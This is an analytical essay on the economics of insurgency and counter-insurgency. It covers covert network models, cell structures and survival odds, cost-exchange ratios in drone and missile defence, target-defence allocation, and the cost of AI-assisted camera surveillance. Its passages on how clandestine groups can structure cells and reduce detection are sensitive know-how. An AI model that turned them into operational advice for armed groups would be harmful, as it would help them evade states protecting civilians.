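The Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, kept records even though it knew the risk. In October 2007 coalition forces captured 109 of its documents near Sinjar, including 44 signed pledges by fighters and 43 reports on personnel, equipment and money. Under one memo, local leaders had to send their information to an administrator every week on a flash drive and keep no copy. The reports became more detailed over time, and the rules required two signatures for every payment. Shapiro and Siegel think the leaders wanted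 to restrain their fighters and to convince local people that the group was not looting. The group may have written down less than the captured papers suggest, since units that kept more files had more for the Americans to find.

### Who should know whom?

Every contact between members helps the group operate, but may also lead the state from one member to another. In *Security and Coordination in a Clandestine Organization*, McCormick and Owen model an underground group as separate cells joined by a communications network, and examine how the network affects the group's ability to withstand a government hunting for its cells. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) find that the same trade-off can explain both hierarchies and cells.

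Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, put numbers on the trade-off. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. The model scores a network by multiplying two measures:

Information: I = n(n − 1) / Σℓᵢⱼ

Secrecy: S = Σαᵢuᵢ

Here n is the number of members, and ℓᵢⱼ is the number of steps a message takes from member i to member j. These steps are added up over all pairs in both directions. If everyone talks directly to everyone else, I equals 1. The chance that member i is the one the state finds is αᵢ, and uᵢ is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. S is therefore the share of the group expected to stay hidden after one discovery.

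Suppose a group has ten members, each equally likely to be the one discovered, and q is the chance that the state then detects any given contact of that person. If q is 20%, a group in which everyone talks to everyone scores 0.72, and a "star", in which nine members talk only to one coordinator, scores 0.48. If q is 80%, the fully connected group scores 0.18 and the star 0.42. For any group larger than two, the star is the better choice once q passes 50%. Phone records raise q because they can show whom a person called even if that person refuses to talk.

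But a coordinator who talks to everybody is easier to find than the others. If the chance of discovery rises with the number of contacts, the coordinator of the ten-member star is the one discovered 36% of the time, in which case the whole group is lost. Under this assumption, the best networks are wheels, rings with some extra links, and structures resembling cells. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) models a leader who designs a network and then hides in it. It also arrives at rings and core-periphery networks, with some members cut off entirely.

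Insurgents may not follow such advice. According to a study that the review describes, the networks behind several attacks in South-East Asia and the 2004 Madrid train bombings grew denser as the attacks approached. The plotters seem to have cared more about carrying out the attack than about rearranging their contacts, especially when they felt safe. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) reports that meetings briefly connected distant parts of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that those links then went dormant. A covert group may be easiest to detect during such bursts of contact.

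Enders and Su (2007), in *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, expect groups to reorganise when governments get better at penetrating them, and work out how this would affect the complexity and success of attacks. *After 9/11*, by Enders and Sandler, offers some evidence of such a change. After September 2001, hostage-taking, which needs a lot of coordination, fell as a share of international terrorist incidents, while simple bombings rose as a share of the deadly ones. However, when Enders and Sandler estimated the dates of change from the data, they found breaks in the mid-1970s and the 1990s, so new surveillance after 2001 cannot be the whole explanation.

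### How long can a group stay hidden?

Suppose that each member has the same chance p of exposure in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n members goes t years without a single exposure is

(1 − p)^(nt)

Ten people in hiding for two years make 20 member-years, and every one of them has to pass without a discovery.

| Yearly chance of exposure per member | Members | Chance that nobody is exposed in two years | Time until that chance falls to 50% |
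|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 67% | 3.4 years |
| 2% | 100 | 1.8% | 4 months |
| 4% | 10 | 44% | 20 months |
| 4% | 100 | 0.03% | 2 months |

Doubling the yearly risk cuts the small group's chance by about a third and the large group's by a factor of about 60. Better monitoring therefore affects large organisations most. Another model in the review supports this. If everyone in a group is in contact with everyone else, and the state detects each contact with probability q, it will probably find any group with at least 1/(2q²) members. This threshold is 200 people if q is 5%, but only 50 if q is 10%.

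The 2% and 4% are illustrations, because nobody has a reliable general estimate of p. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated the yearly chance that any one person would leak a secret and expose it. He used three secrets that had been exposed: surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His highest estimate was about 0.02%, which would give 100 people a 95% chance of keeping a secret for two years. Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the secret-keepers and counted only leaks from inside. Insurgents also have a state looking for them, so their risk should be much higher.

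The formula gives the chance that nobody is exposed, which is a good guide to the group's survival only when one exposure brings down the whole group. If each IRA fighter had faced a 2% risk of exposure each year, the IRA would have lost about 12 of its 600 or so fighters a year, and the chance of losing nobody would have been about one in 200,000. It could still have continued indefinitely by recruiting 12 new members a year.

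### What cells change

Members' risks are not really independent, because a captured member may betray the people he knows. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) argue in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* that how much the authorities can get out of detainees affects how a group organises itself. If everyone in a group of 100 knows everyone else, one arrest could lead to them all, and the group's chance of surviving two years at the lower risk is then 1.8%.

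Monitoring still hurts a group that is divided into cells, but far less than it would without them. If the same 100 people form ten cells of ten with no links between them, and exposing one member destroys that member's whole cell, the chance that nobody is exposed is still 1.8%. But each cell has a 67% chance of surviving, so on average 67 people are still free after two years, and the chance of losing all ten cells is about 1 in 60,000. If the yearly risk doubles to 4%, the average number still free falls to 44.

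Real cells need some links to work together. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) simulates captures that spread along these links. When a member is captured, each of his contacts has a fixed probability of being captured too. The networks behind the September 2001 and Madrid attacks held up well when this probability was below about 20%, but deteriorated quickly above that. The September 2001 network had 62 people with about five contacts each, so at 20% each capture leads to roughly one more. Above that level, arrests can multiply through the group.

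The Francs-tireurs et Partisans, a French resistance organisation, coped better with moderate risk. Its basic unit had two teams of three fighters, with a deputy ready to take over if the leader was captured. Three units made a section, three sections a company and three companies a battalion, so no capture directly exposed many people, but messages had to pass through a long chain. The thresholds are approximate because Gutfraind reconstructed this network from a historical account of an ideal that the resistance did not always follow, and the data on the September 2001 and Madrid networks come from press reports.

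Dividing into cells does not necessarily make a group less violent. A 1977 staff report for the IRA's headquarters, cited by Shapiro, set out a reorganisation meant to limit security breaches while keeping enough operational control. A statistical study of IRA bombings, described in the review, found that the underlying rate of attacks rose in the period when the organisation broke up into smaller cells. Other circumstances changed between periods, so the cells may not have caused the rise, but they did not stop the IRA from bombing.

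Cells that share something can fail together. A single forger who supplies all ten cells can expose all ten, just as one flaw exposed thousands of Dahua cameras. Members may also take risks that mostly endanger others. *Network Externalities and the Structure of Terror Networks* (Enders and Jindapon, 2010) shows that when members choose how much to communicate, the group can end up worse off than if a central leadership had decided. A leadership could correct this, but only by communicating with the cells.

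Arresting the best-connected person may achieve less than it seems. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) finds that networks that balance secrecy and communication withstand the loss of such people well. The research on the South-East Asian and Madrid networks suggests targeting an entire cell instead, and perhaps letting plotters feel safe until they have made more contacts. Waiting would expose more of the group, but if the police wait too long, the attack goes ahead.

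Some movements avoid the problem by operating openly. In Gutfraind's simulations, when efficiency matters more than resilience and the risk of arrests spreading is high enough, the best network connects everyone, because limiting the spread would sacrifice too much efficiency. Gutfraind compares this to non-violent movements that organise openly even under severe repression because openness helps them recruit. Armed groups can rarely do the same, since their members would face arrest or attack as soon as the state knew who they were.

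### Can small covert teams still operate?

If monitoring affects large organisations most, small teams might cope. Two articles in Small Wars Journal discussed this in 2026 in relation to the state's own covert teams. *Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance and the Renewal of Irregular Warfare*, published in February, proposes a doctrine of "signature reduction", in which a team manages the physical and digital traces it leaves, and argues fairly confidently that this can restore the team's freedom to move. It treats human judgement as decisive and argues that neither more tradecraft nor a technology race would be enough without it.

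*One Operator Cannot Resist the Surveillance Economy*, published in July, sounds gloomier. It uses the same five kinds of data as the FBI and argues that no individual or small team can keep up with an economy that collects them. It adds that surveillance can do damage without detecting anyone, because operators restrict their movements, their organisations impose cautious rules, and missions become more expensive and less effective. Yet it recommends the same doctrine, with more institutional support. The disagreement is mostly about how much a team can do by itself.

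Neither article gives cases or detection rates, so they do not establish whether the doctrine works. The survival formula suggests that much depends on how long the team stays. If six people in a heavily monitored city each have a 50% yearly chance of exposure, the team has an 85% chance of getting through a two-week mission without an exposure, but only a 1.6% chance of getting through a year. This assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time, although arriving and acting are probably the most dangerous moments.

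Insurgents usually have to stay for years, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with a visiting team of foreign agents. But many live under their own names where they grew up, with real jobs and relatives, whereas a foreign agent may need an invented past that can survive a check against many databases.

### Does an attacker need to be lucky only once?

In October 1984 an IRA bomb killed five people at a hotel in Brighton but missed its main target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. Afterwards the IRA told the British government, "we only have to be lucky once", and said the government would have to be lucky always.

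The arithmetic partly supports the IRA. Suppose a plot has five steps, such as raising money and obtaining materials, and the state has a 30% chance of detecting and stopping it at each one. The plot has a 17% chance of succeeding (0.7⁵), but if the group can make ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 84%. Detection also has to lead to action in time. Gutfraind points out that the authorities had captured some members of the September 2001 network before the attacks but did not question them soon enough to find the rest.

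However, a group usually loses members when a plot fails. If it has 20 members, loses four with each failure and cannot replace them, it can make only five attempts, and its chance of at least one success falls to 60%. The state may also learn from each failure. If its chance of detecting the plot at each step rises by five percentage points after every attempt, from 30% on the first to 50% on the fifth, the group's chance of at least one success falls to 38%.

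"Lucky once" also assumes that one success is enough. Killing Thatcher would have been a huge blow to Britain, but it might not have made Britain withdraw its troops from Northern Ireland. When the state hunts the insurgents, the roles reverse and the state needs to be lucky only once. A member can avoid discovery for ten years and still be exposed in the eleventh if the police find his name on a chart.

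The IRA's claim is strongest for a group that can easily replace its losses. But Shapiro and Siegel note that recruiting is dangerous. A group that loses four people in each of nine failed attempts must recruit 36 people to replace them. If one recruit in 50 secretly works for the state, the group has a 52% chance of admitting at least one informer.

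## Does it cost more to protect targets than to attack them?

Stopping an attack usually costs more than mounting it, sometimes hundreds of times more. This rarely ruins a state, because states have much more money than insurgents and often protect things worth more than the defence. The gap can also close, as in Ukraine, where small interceptor drones now cost less than the long-range attack drones they destroy.

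### The ratio and what it leaves out

As a formula, the cost-exchange ratio is

R = nD / A

Here A is the cost of the attack, D is the price of one interceptor (or whatever else the defender uses), and n is the number needed. If R is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker.

The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that explodes on hitting its target, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to produce (Feldstein, 2026, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*). An American Patriot interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and crews normally fire two at each target. Firing two at a $35,000 Shahed therefore costs about 211 times as much as the drone (2 × $3.7 million / $35,000). The multiple is 148 for a $50,000 drone and 370 for a $20,000 one.

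Whether the defender can afford this depends on the two budgets. If the state has to answer every attack in the same way, it runs out of money before the insurgents do only if

R > Bₛ / Bᵢ

where Bₛ is the state's budget for defence against these attacks and Bᵢ is what the insurgents can spend on mounting them. Suppose the insurgents have $5 million a year for drones and the state has $500 million for air defence, a budget ratio of 100. The state can afford to stop 67 drones, which cost the insurgents only $2.3 million. But a state with $5 billion could stop all 142 drones the insurgents can buy and still have more than $3.9 billion left. The cost-exchange ratio is 211 in both cases.

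Neither ratio says whether an interceptor was worth firing. That depends on what the attack would have destroyed:

nD < pL

L is the loss if the attack succeeds, and p is how much firing reduces the chance that it does. If two Patriots reduce that chance by 90 percentage points, they are worth firing when the target is worth more than about $8.2 million. That rules out using them to save a $2 million warehouse, but not a $300 million radar like the one Iran destroyed at an air base in Jordan in 2026.

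*Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies this reasoning to the Red Sea, where the US Navy defended ships against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. News reports described $2 million missiles shooting down $2,000 drones, a ratio of 1,000. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from a NATO-accredited research centre, gives a range of 2 to 100, because it assumes that the Houthis' weapons cost between $30,000 and $1 million. Both articles argue that the ratio is misleading on its own. The shipping the navy was protecting accounted for about 10% of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. The destroyer USS Gravely once stopped a cruise missile with gunfire that probably cost less than the missile, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the $2 billion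 ship and its crew.

The argument from value should include only losses that the defence prevents. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa despite the defence, which added billions to their costs, according to *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. CSIS accepts that the United States could not afford to intercept Houthi missiles indefinitely, and sees interceptors as a way to gain time.

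### Roadside bombs

The best-known example from an insurgency is the roadside bomb. JIEDDO, the Pentagon's organisation for defeating these bombs, estimated that the average one cost $265 in 2009, down from $1,125 in 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that JIEDDO received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011, or about $3 billion a year. USA Today put total spending by 2013, including armoured vehicles, at $75 billion or more.

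In 2011 insurgents in Afghanistan planted about 16,000 bombs. At $265 each, the parts would have cost $4.2 million, and JIEDDO's average yearly budget was about 700 times that. This is only a rough cost-exchange ratio, because the budget also covered Iraq and paid for research and for intelligence on the bomb-makers. It also doesn't show whether the spending reduced the bombs' effect. But $265 is too low a figure for an attack, because it leaves out the people who built and planted the bomb, some of whom the Americans killed or captured. For an insurgency that struggles to recruit, these people may be harder to replace than the parts.

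### Drones and missiles

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows that a side can do well in each exchange and still suffer much more damage than its opponent. Before the ceasefire, Iran fired more than 1,300 missiles and launched more than 4,400 drone attacks, which cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion at Feldstein's prices. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that the war cost the US defence department about $40 billion. Munitions made up $26.1 billion of that, including the bombs and missiles that US forces used against Iran. The United States and its partners intercepted up to 90% of the weapons aimed at American bases. The rest did between $4 billion and $9.4 billion of damage to the bases, but CSIS found little evidence that they materially restricted American operations.

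Forty billion dollars is a little over 0.1% of annual American economic output. Feldstein puts the damage to Iran's economy at $270 billion, equivalent to 57% of its yearly output. However, Iran's government survived, and it imposed large costs on countries that had not attacked it, including Qatar, which lost 17% of its liquefied natural gas exports.

The United States came closer to running out of interceptors than of money. It had 2,330 of the newest Patriot missiles before the war with Iran and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, and new ones take about three and a half years to arrive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that the stock fell below 1,000 after fighting resumed. At the pace of the first 39 days, 1,000 missiles would last about a month, though Iran has been launching fewer weapons since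 fighting resumed.

Attackers run short of weapons too. JINSA's *Cost Estimates During the U.S. Israel Iran War* (2025) puts the cost of the 574 medium-range missiles that Iran launched at Israel in June 2025 at between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion. About 57 hit populated areas, so each of those hits cost Iran between $18 million and $115 million. That is more than the price of an interceptor for THAAD, an American system that helped to stop the missiles, which Feldstein puts at $12.7 million. Iran used between a third and a half of its medium-range missiles in 12 days, while the United States used 14% of its THAAD interceptors. JINSA advocates close military ties between the United States and Israel. Its cost per hit would be lower if it also counted hits on military bases outside towns.

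In Ukraine, about 90% of Russia's Shahed drones fail to reach their targets, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. If each costs $35,000, Russia spends about $350,000 for every one that reaches its target. Ukraine stops many of them with heavy machine guns or false satellite-navigation signals, so firing two Patriot missiles at one Shahed is an extreme case.

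In the most lopsided exchange of the war, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks hidden near Russian air bases, and Russia intercepted almost none of them. Ukraine announced that it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that it had hit perhaps 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. At $10,000 each, which is probably too high, the drones cost $1.2 million in total. If the ten aircraft were worth only $50 million each, Russia lost more than 400 times as much. These figures compare damage with the cost of the attack, so they are not a cost-exchange ratio, and they leave out the 18 months Ukraine spent preparing. Some of the bombers are also worth more to Russia than their price, because it no longer makes them.

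### When the defence becomes cheaper

Ukraine has spent years developing small drones that fly into attack drones. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that they cost about $1,000 each and that the United States and its allies asked for them after using billions of dollars' worth of missiles in the first three days of the Iran war. An August 2026 Delo.ua article is titled *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* ("Up to 50 times cheaper than a Shahed"). Broad Horizon, a secondary source, puts the price between $1,000 and $2,500 and credits these drones with more than 70% of Shahed kills.

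| Attack | Cost of attack | Defence | Cost of defence | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed | $20,000–50,000 | Two Patriots | $7.4 million | 148–370 |
| Iranian ballistic missile | $1–2 million | Two Patriots | $7.4 million | 3.7–7.4 |
| Iranian ballistic missile | $1–2 million | One THAAD interceptor | $12.7 million | 6–13 |
| Shahed | $20,000–50,000 | One interceptor drone | $1,000 | 0.02–0.05 |
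| Shahed | $20,000–50,000 | Five interceptor drones at $2,500 | $12,500 | 0.25–0.63 |

In the last two rows, defence costs less than attack, even if four out of five interceptors miss. At $2,500 per interceptor, shooting down a $20,000 Shahed costs less than the drone itself as long as more than one in eight interceptors hits. These prices exclude radars and crews, which Patriots also need.

The saving depends on having the cheap interceptor in the right place. Stopping one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). American and Indian companies are racing to build interceptors for about $5,000 each (Stephen N R, *Iran war's new defence lesson*).

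Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop cheaply, because they travel at several kilometres per second. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by an American air-defence officer, agrees with the US commander in the Middle East that the United States has "flipped the cost curve" for drones, but warns against applying the same thinking to missiles. Livingstone's *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway* (2026) reports that companies are developing alternatives to the Patriot, and that officials hoped to see some in use by the end of 2026.

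### How far this carries over to insurgencies

The fighting in Ukraine and Iran is between states. Before the war Iran could build perhaps thousands of drones a month and had at least 2,500 ballistic missiles, far beyond the means of a group hiding among civilians. The Houthis are closer to an insurgency, but they govern territory and receive missiles from Iran. The prices in these wars are a better guide to insurgency than the volumes. A few insurgents might get a Shahed, but they could not launch a thousand in a week, so a state fighting them would be less likely to run out of interceptors.

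Insurgents are more likely to use small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, which armed groups in several countries already build or adapt. A $1,000 interceptor costs twice as much as a $500 drone, so even after the recent fall in prices, stopping the cheapest attacks costs more than launching them. Almost any state could afford that difference. The harder problem would be noticing the drone in time and having an interceptor within range.

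Most protection against insurgents consists of guards, barriers and searches, which the state pays for whether or not anyone attacks. The state's spending per attack can therefore rise because its defences are working. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year guarding 1,000 buildings, and insurgents mount ten attacks that year at $2,000 each. The state spends $10 million per attack, 5,000 times what the insurgents spend. If better-trained guards then deter nine of the ten attacks at no extra cost, the ratio rises to 50,000, although the state is much safer.

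### The attacker chooses last

A state usually decides which sites to guard before the insurgents decide which to attack, so the insurgents can look for the weakest one. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out how a defender should divide its budget when the attacker responds to that division.

Suppose a city has $8 million to protect a parliament, a railway station and a museum. A successful attack would be worth 100 to the insurgents at the parliament, 60 at the station and 20 at the museum. An attack on an unguarded site always succeeds, and each $1 million spent on a site cuts the chance of success there by ten percentage points.

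If the state spends everything on the parliament, an attack there is worth only 20 on average, so the insurgents attack the station and gain 60. If it divides the money equally, they attack the parliament and gain 73. Its best option is to spend $5.5 million on the parliament and $2.5 million on the station. An attack on either is then worth 45, and an attack on the unguarded museum is worth only 20. This follows the rule in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) that the defender should make the attacker's best option worth as little as possible, which holds even if the two sides value the sites differently.

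Doubling the budget to $16 million would reduce the value of the insurgents' best option from 45 to about 18. The second $8 million would reduce it by only 27, compared with 55 for the first, partly because the museum now needs guards as well. A real country has thousands of stations, markets and schools, so the state soon can't afford to protect each one well enough to make insurgents choose another.

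Powell also considers spending on intelligence, border defence or operations against the group, which protects every site at once. Suppose the city spends $4 million on finding plots and the other $4 million on the parliament. An attack on the parliament or the station is then worth 60 if nobody discovers the plot. Intelligence that stops a quarter of plots reduces this to 45, as good as spending everything on guards, and intelligence that stops half reduces it to 30. The main economic argument for surveillance is that insurgents cannot avoid it just by choosing another target. How much surveillance a state can buy for $4 million depends on the cost of monitoring people.

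Guarding a site may also reveal that the state is worried about it. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender that knows which sites are weak and an attacker that does not. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage an attack would do there, but may also show the attacker where to strike. The defender may therefore do better to spread its money as if it did not know which sites were weak.

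### Do attacks move elsewhere?

Airport screening is the classic test of whether protecting one target shifts attacks to others. The United States began searching all airline passengers in 1973, after a wave of hijackings. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes, 1977) found screening highly effective but expensive. It added $194 million to security costs from 1973 to 1976, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million for each hijacking it deterred, which implies 21 to 60 fewer hijackings. The cost excludes the time passengers spent queueing.

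*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tracked several kinds of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988, to see whether attackers who were blocked from one kind switched to another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Strengthening embassies had a similar effect. Fewer attackers seized buildings and held hostages inside, but officials were still exposed when they left the embassy, and assassinations rose in the long run.

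Another study, *Testing a rational choice model*, found that screening made new hijacking attempts less likely, but that the policies it examined deterred ordinary hijackers rather than terrorists. Many hijackers of that period wanted money or a flight to Cuba. This finding is hard to reconcile with Enders and Sandler's result, because terrorists who kept attacking aircraft can hardly have switched to other targets. The two studies classify attacks differently, and neither compared airports that installed detectors with similar airports that did not. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions page, *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, rates the evidence that screening reduces hijackings as "Promising". That seems about right, though the evidence on what terrorists did instead is weaker.

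Protecting a target can save lives even if insurgents attack elsewhere instead. Suppose barriers prevent 20 attacks that would have killed four people each, and the insurgents mount 12 attacks elsewhere that kill two each. The barriers save 56 lives. But if each of the 12 attacks kills seven people, four more people die than would have died without the barriers. Assassinations are a worrying substitute for hijackings because most hijackers released their passengers, whereas an assassin sets out to kill.

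### Can insurgents bankrupt a state?

In a 2004 video Osama bin Laden described al-Qaeda's policy as "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy". He put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $500,000 for al-Qaeda and more than $500 billion for the United States, a million times as much. He also boasted that al-Qaeda could make American generals rush anywhere by sending two men to raise its flag.

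Bin Laden seems to have adopted this strategy late. According to Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), he first expected the attacks to make the United States withdraw from the Middle East, and he began to talk about bankruptcy after the United States instead drove al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan. By contrast, The Cipher Brief describes Iran's use of cheap drones as a calculated campaign of economic exhaustion, and argues that it is working.

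Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, ask how much of America's burden after 2001 was necessary. They define the yearly benefit of a security measure as

benefit = (attacks per year without the measure) × (loss per attack) × (reduction in risk)

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks at which the measure breaks even:

N = C / (L × r)

By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion more a year on domestic security and related intelligence than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart assume that older measures and a more alert public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. They estimate the loss from a fairly small attack, like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, at $100 million. The new spending would break even only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 such attacks a year ($75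 billion / ($100 million × 0.45)), or more than four a day.

The threshold falls as attacks become more costly. It is 33 attacks a year if each costs $5 billion, their upper estimate for an attack like the 2005 London bombings. It drops to a little under one a year for attacks as costly as 11 September, at $200 billion, and to about one every 30 years for a $5 trillion nuclear explosion in New York. The assumed 45% reduction is generous, and the $75 billion leaves out private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

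One objection is that attacks may be rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart reply that, without the measures, terrorism would pose a risk that regulators usually find unacceptable only if the measures were preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year. The plots uncovered since 2001 would have killed far fewer, they argue, even if all had succeeded. They also note that hardly any of the threats officials worried about in 2001 came true. A critic could answer that nobody knows how many plots the measures deterred people from starting.

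A more serious objection is that the loss from an attack includes what the government does afterwards. If another large attack would lead to another war costing trillions, preventing it is worth far more than the direct damage avoided. Mueller and Stewart think it would be better to avoid the overreaction, and that doing so would cost much less than guarding everything. This is sensible advice to a government that can control its own response, but a security agency that expects its government to overreact has a stronger case for spending more on prevention.

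The test also averages good measures with bad ones. Mueller and Stewart think that strengthening cockpit doors may have been worth the money but that putting armed marshals on flights was not.

Some of the burden, then, was America's own choice. A ship's captain must fire at an approaching missile or risk the crew, but the United States did not have to spend $1.2 billion a year on airport body scanners without first comparing their costs and benefits. In the published version of their paper, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), Mueller and Stewart estimate extra direct spending over the decade at $690 billion and indirect costs, such as passengers' delays, at another $417 billion. They also cite an estimate that airport security led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year because people drove instead of flying.

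Even this spending did not bankrupt the United States. A trillion dollars over ten years was less than 1% of its economic output. Al-Qaeda made America poorer but lost its base and many of its leaders.

Protection is easier to justify where attacks are common. Under the same 45% assumption, a programme costing $3 billion a year, about JIEDDO's average, would break even against 10,000 bombs a year if each would otherwise do about $670,000 of harm. The harm from one death or serious injury could easily exceed that. A state facing an active insurgency can therefore justify much more protection per person than the United States could at home, but it often has less money to pay for it.

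## What does AI make cheaper in watching a population, and what stays expensive?

AI has made it far cheaper to look through what sensors collect, but it has done much less to cut the cost of installing sensors, checking suspicions on the ground, arresting people and keeping officers loyal. Suppose a city has $4 million a year to spend on finding plots. At 2014 American prices, one year's budget would pay for a team in five cars to follow one person secretly, around the clock, for about 20 months. At 2026 prices, it would pay for an AI model to analyse a picture from each of 4,200 cameras every ten seconds for a year, but would leave no money for anyone to act on what the model detected.

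### Following people by hand

The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87. To match the ratio of employees to people, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police employees. If each cost as much as an FBI agent did in 2014, about $131,000 a year, the total would be roughly $250 billion a year. That is somewhat too high, because many Stasi employees were guards, clerks and drivers.

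The figure for an FBI agent comes from Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), which calculates what it cost American investigators to track a suspect by different methods.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
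| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the phone company | $0.04–4.17 | $30–2,800 |

Nearly all of the difference in cost is labour. A beeper's signal carries only a few miles, so two agents still have to drive behind the suspect day and night. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, plus a $40 monthly fee. The five-car team costs 770 times as much as the GPS device.

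These figures leave out equipment and the time needed to study the results, and they assume that the police already know whom to follow. Even so, tailing each of the IRA's 600 or so fighters by car for a year would have cost about $1.4 billion at these prices. Phone records did more than GPS to reduce the need to identify suspects in advance, because a state can collect everybody's records and look for suspects afterwards.

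The high cost of surveillance used to protect people who had done nothing wrong. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani want the law to replace this lost protection. They argue that courts should treat a new method as a search under the constitution if it costs a tenth or less of the old one, which usually means that the police need a warrant. Where the police obey the courts, and only there, this makes each additional target expensive again. If a warrant takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour, obtaining one for each of ten million people would cost $5 billion.

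### Having AI watch the cameras

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, sound or image data. The yearly cost of having a model look at cameras is

C = N × (31,536,000 / s) × k × P

N is the number of cameras, 31,536,000 is the number of seconds in a year, s is the number of seconds between pictures, k is the number of tokens in a picture, and P is the price of a token.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of using AI to process pictures from cameras across the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one picture from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per picture and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would then produce 3.15 million pictures a year, which would cost $315 to process, and the total for all the cameras would be about $32 billion a year.

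Ten cents is a real price, but it is for a fairly basic model, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the price tracker LLM Suite listed at that rate in June 2026. Google charges 30 cents for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although CloudPrice's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* lists an offer at 15 cents. Stronger models cost much more. Google Cloud has a promotional price of 75 cents for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026, and charges $4 for Gemini 4 Argon from December.

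| Model | Price per million input tokens | One camera for a year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $315 | $32 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cheapest offer | $0.15 | $473 | $47 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's price | $0.30 | $946 | $95 billion |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $2,365 | $237 billion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $12,614 | $1.26 trillion |

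Moving to the current version of Google's cheapest model therefore triples the bill. Patel nevertheless expects the total to fall to $3 billion after a year and $300 million after two, reasoning that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The higher prices in the table are consistent with this, since the newer models can do more. A state that only wants to count the people standing at a corner can keep using a basic model, and should be able to find a cheaper one later. But it would be unwise to count on a tenfold fall every year. If prices fell threefold a year, the $95 billion bill would take three years to drop to $3.5 billion.

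The formula omits the cost of the model's output. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $2.50 per million output tokens, so a 100-token note on every picture would add $79 billion to the $95 billion. Pictures taken ten seconds apart will also miss many brief events, such as two people handing over a bag in two seconds. Analysing a picture every second would raise the $95 billion to $946 billion. But a simple motion detector can skip pictures in which nothing has changed, which would cut the cost by 90% if nine pictures in ten were unchanged.

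Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union estimated that AI analysis costs roughly 10 cents per hour of video, close to the 11 cents calculated from Google's 30-cent price. A guard who earns $25 an hour and watches 20 screens costs $1.25 per camera-hour, and nobody can watch 20 screens attentively for long.

Patel's count of cameras may be about right. In a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, employees of OpenAI and Google put the number in the United States at about 70 million in 2018. But many of these cameras belong to shops and other private owners, so the government would first have to obtain the feeds.

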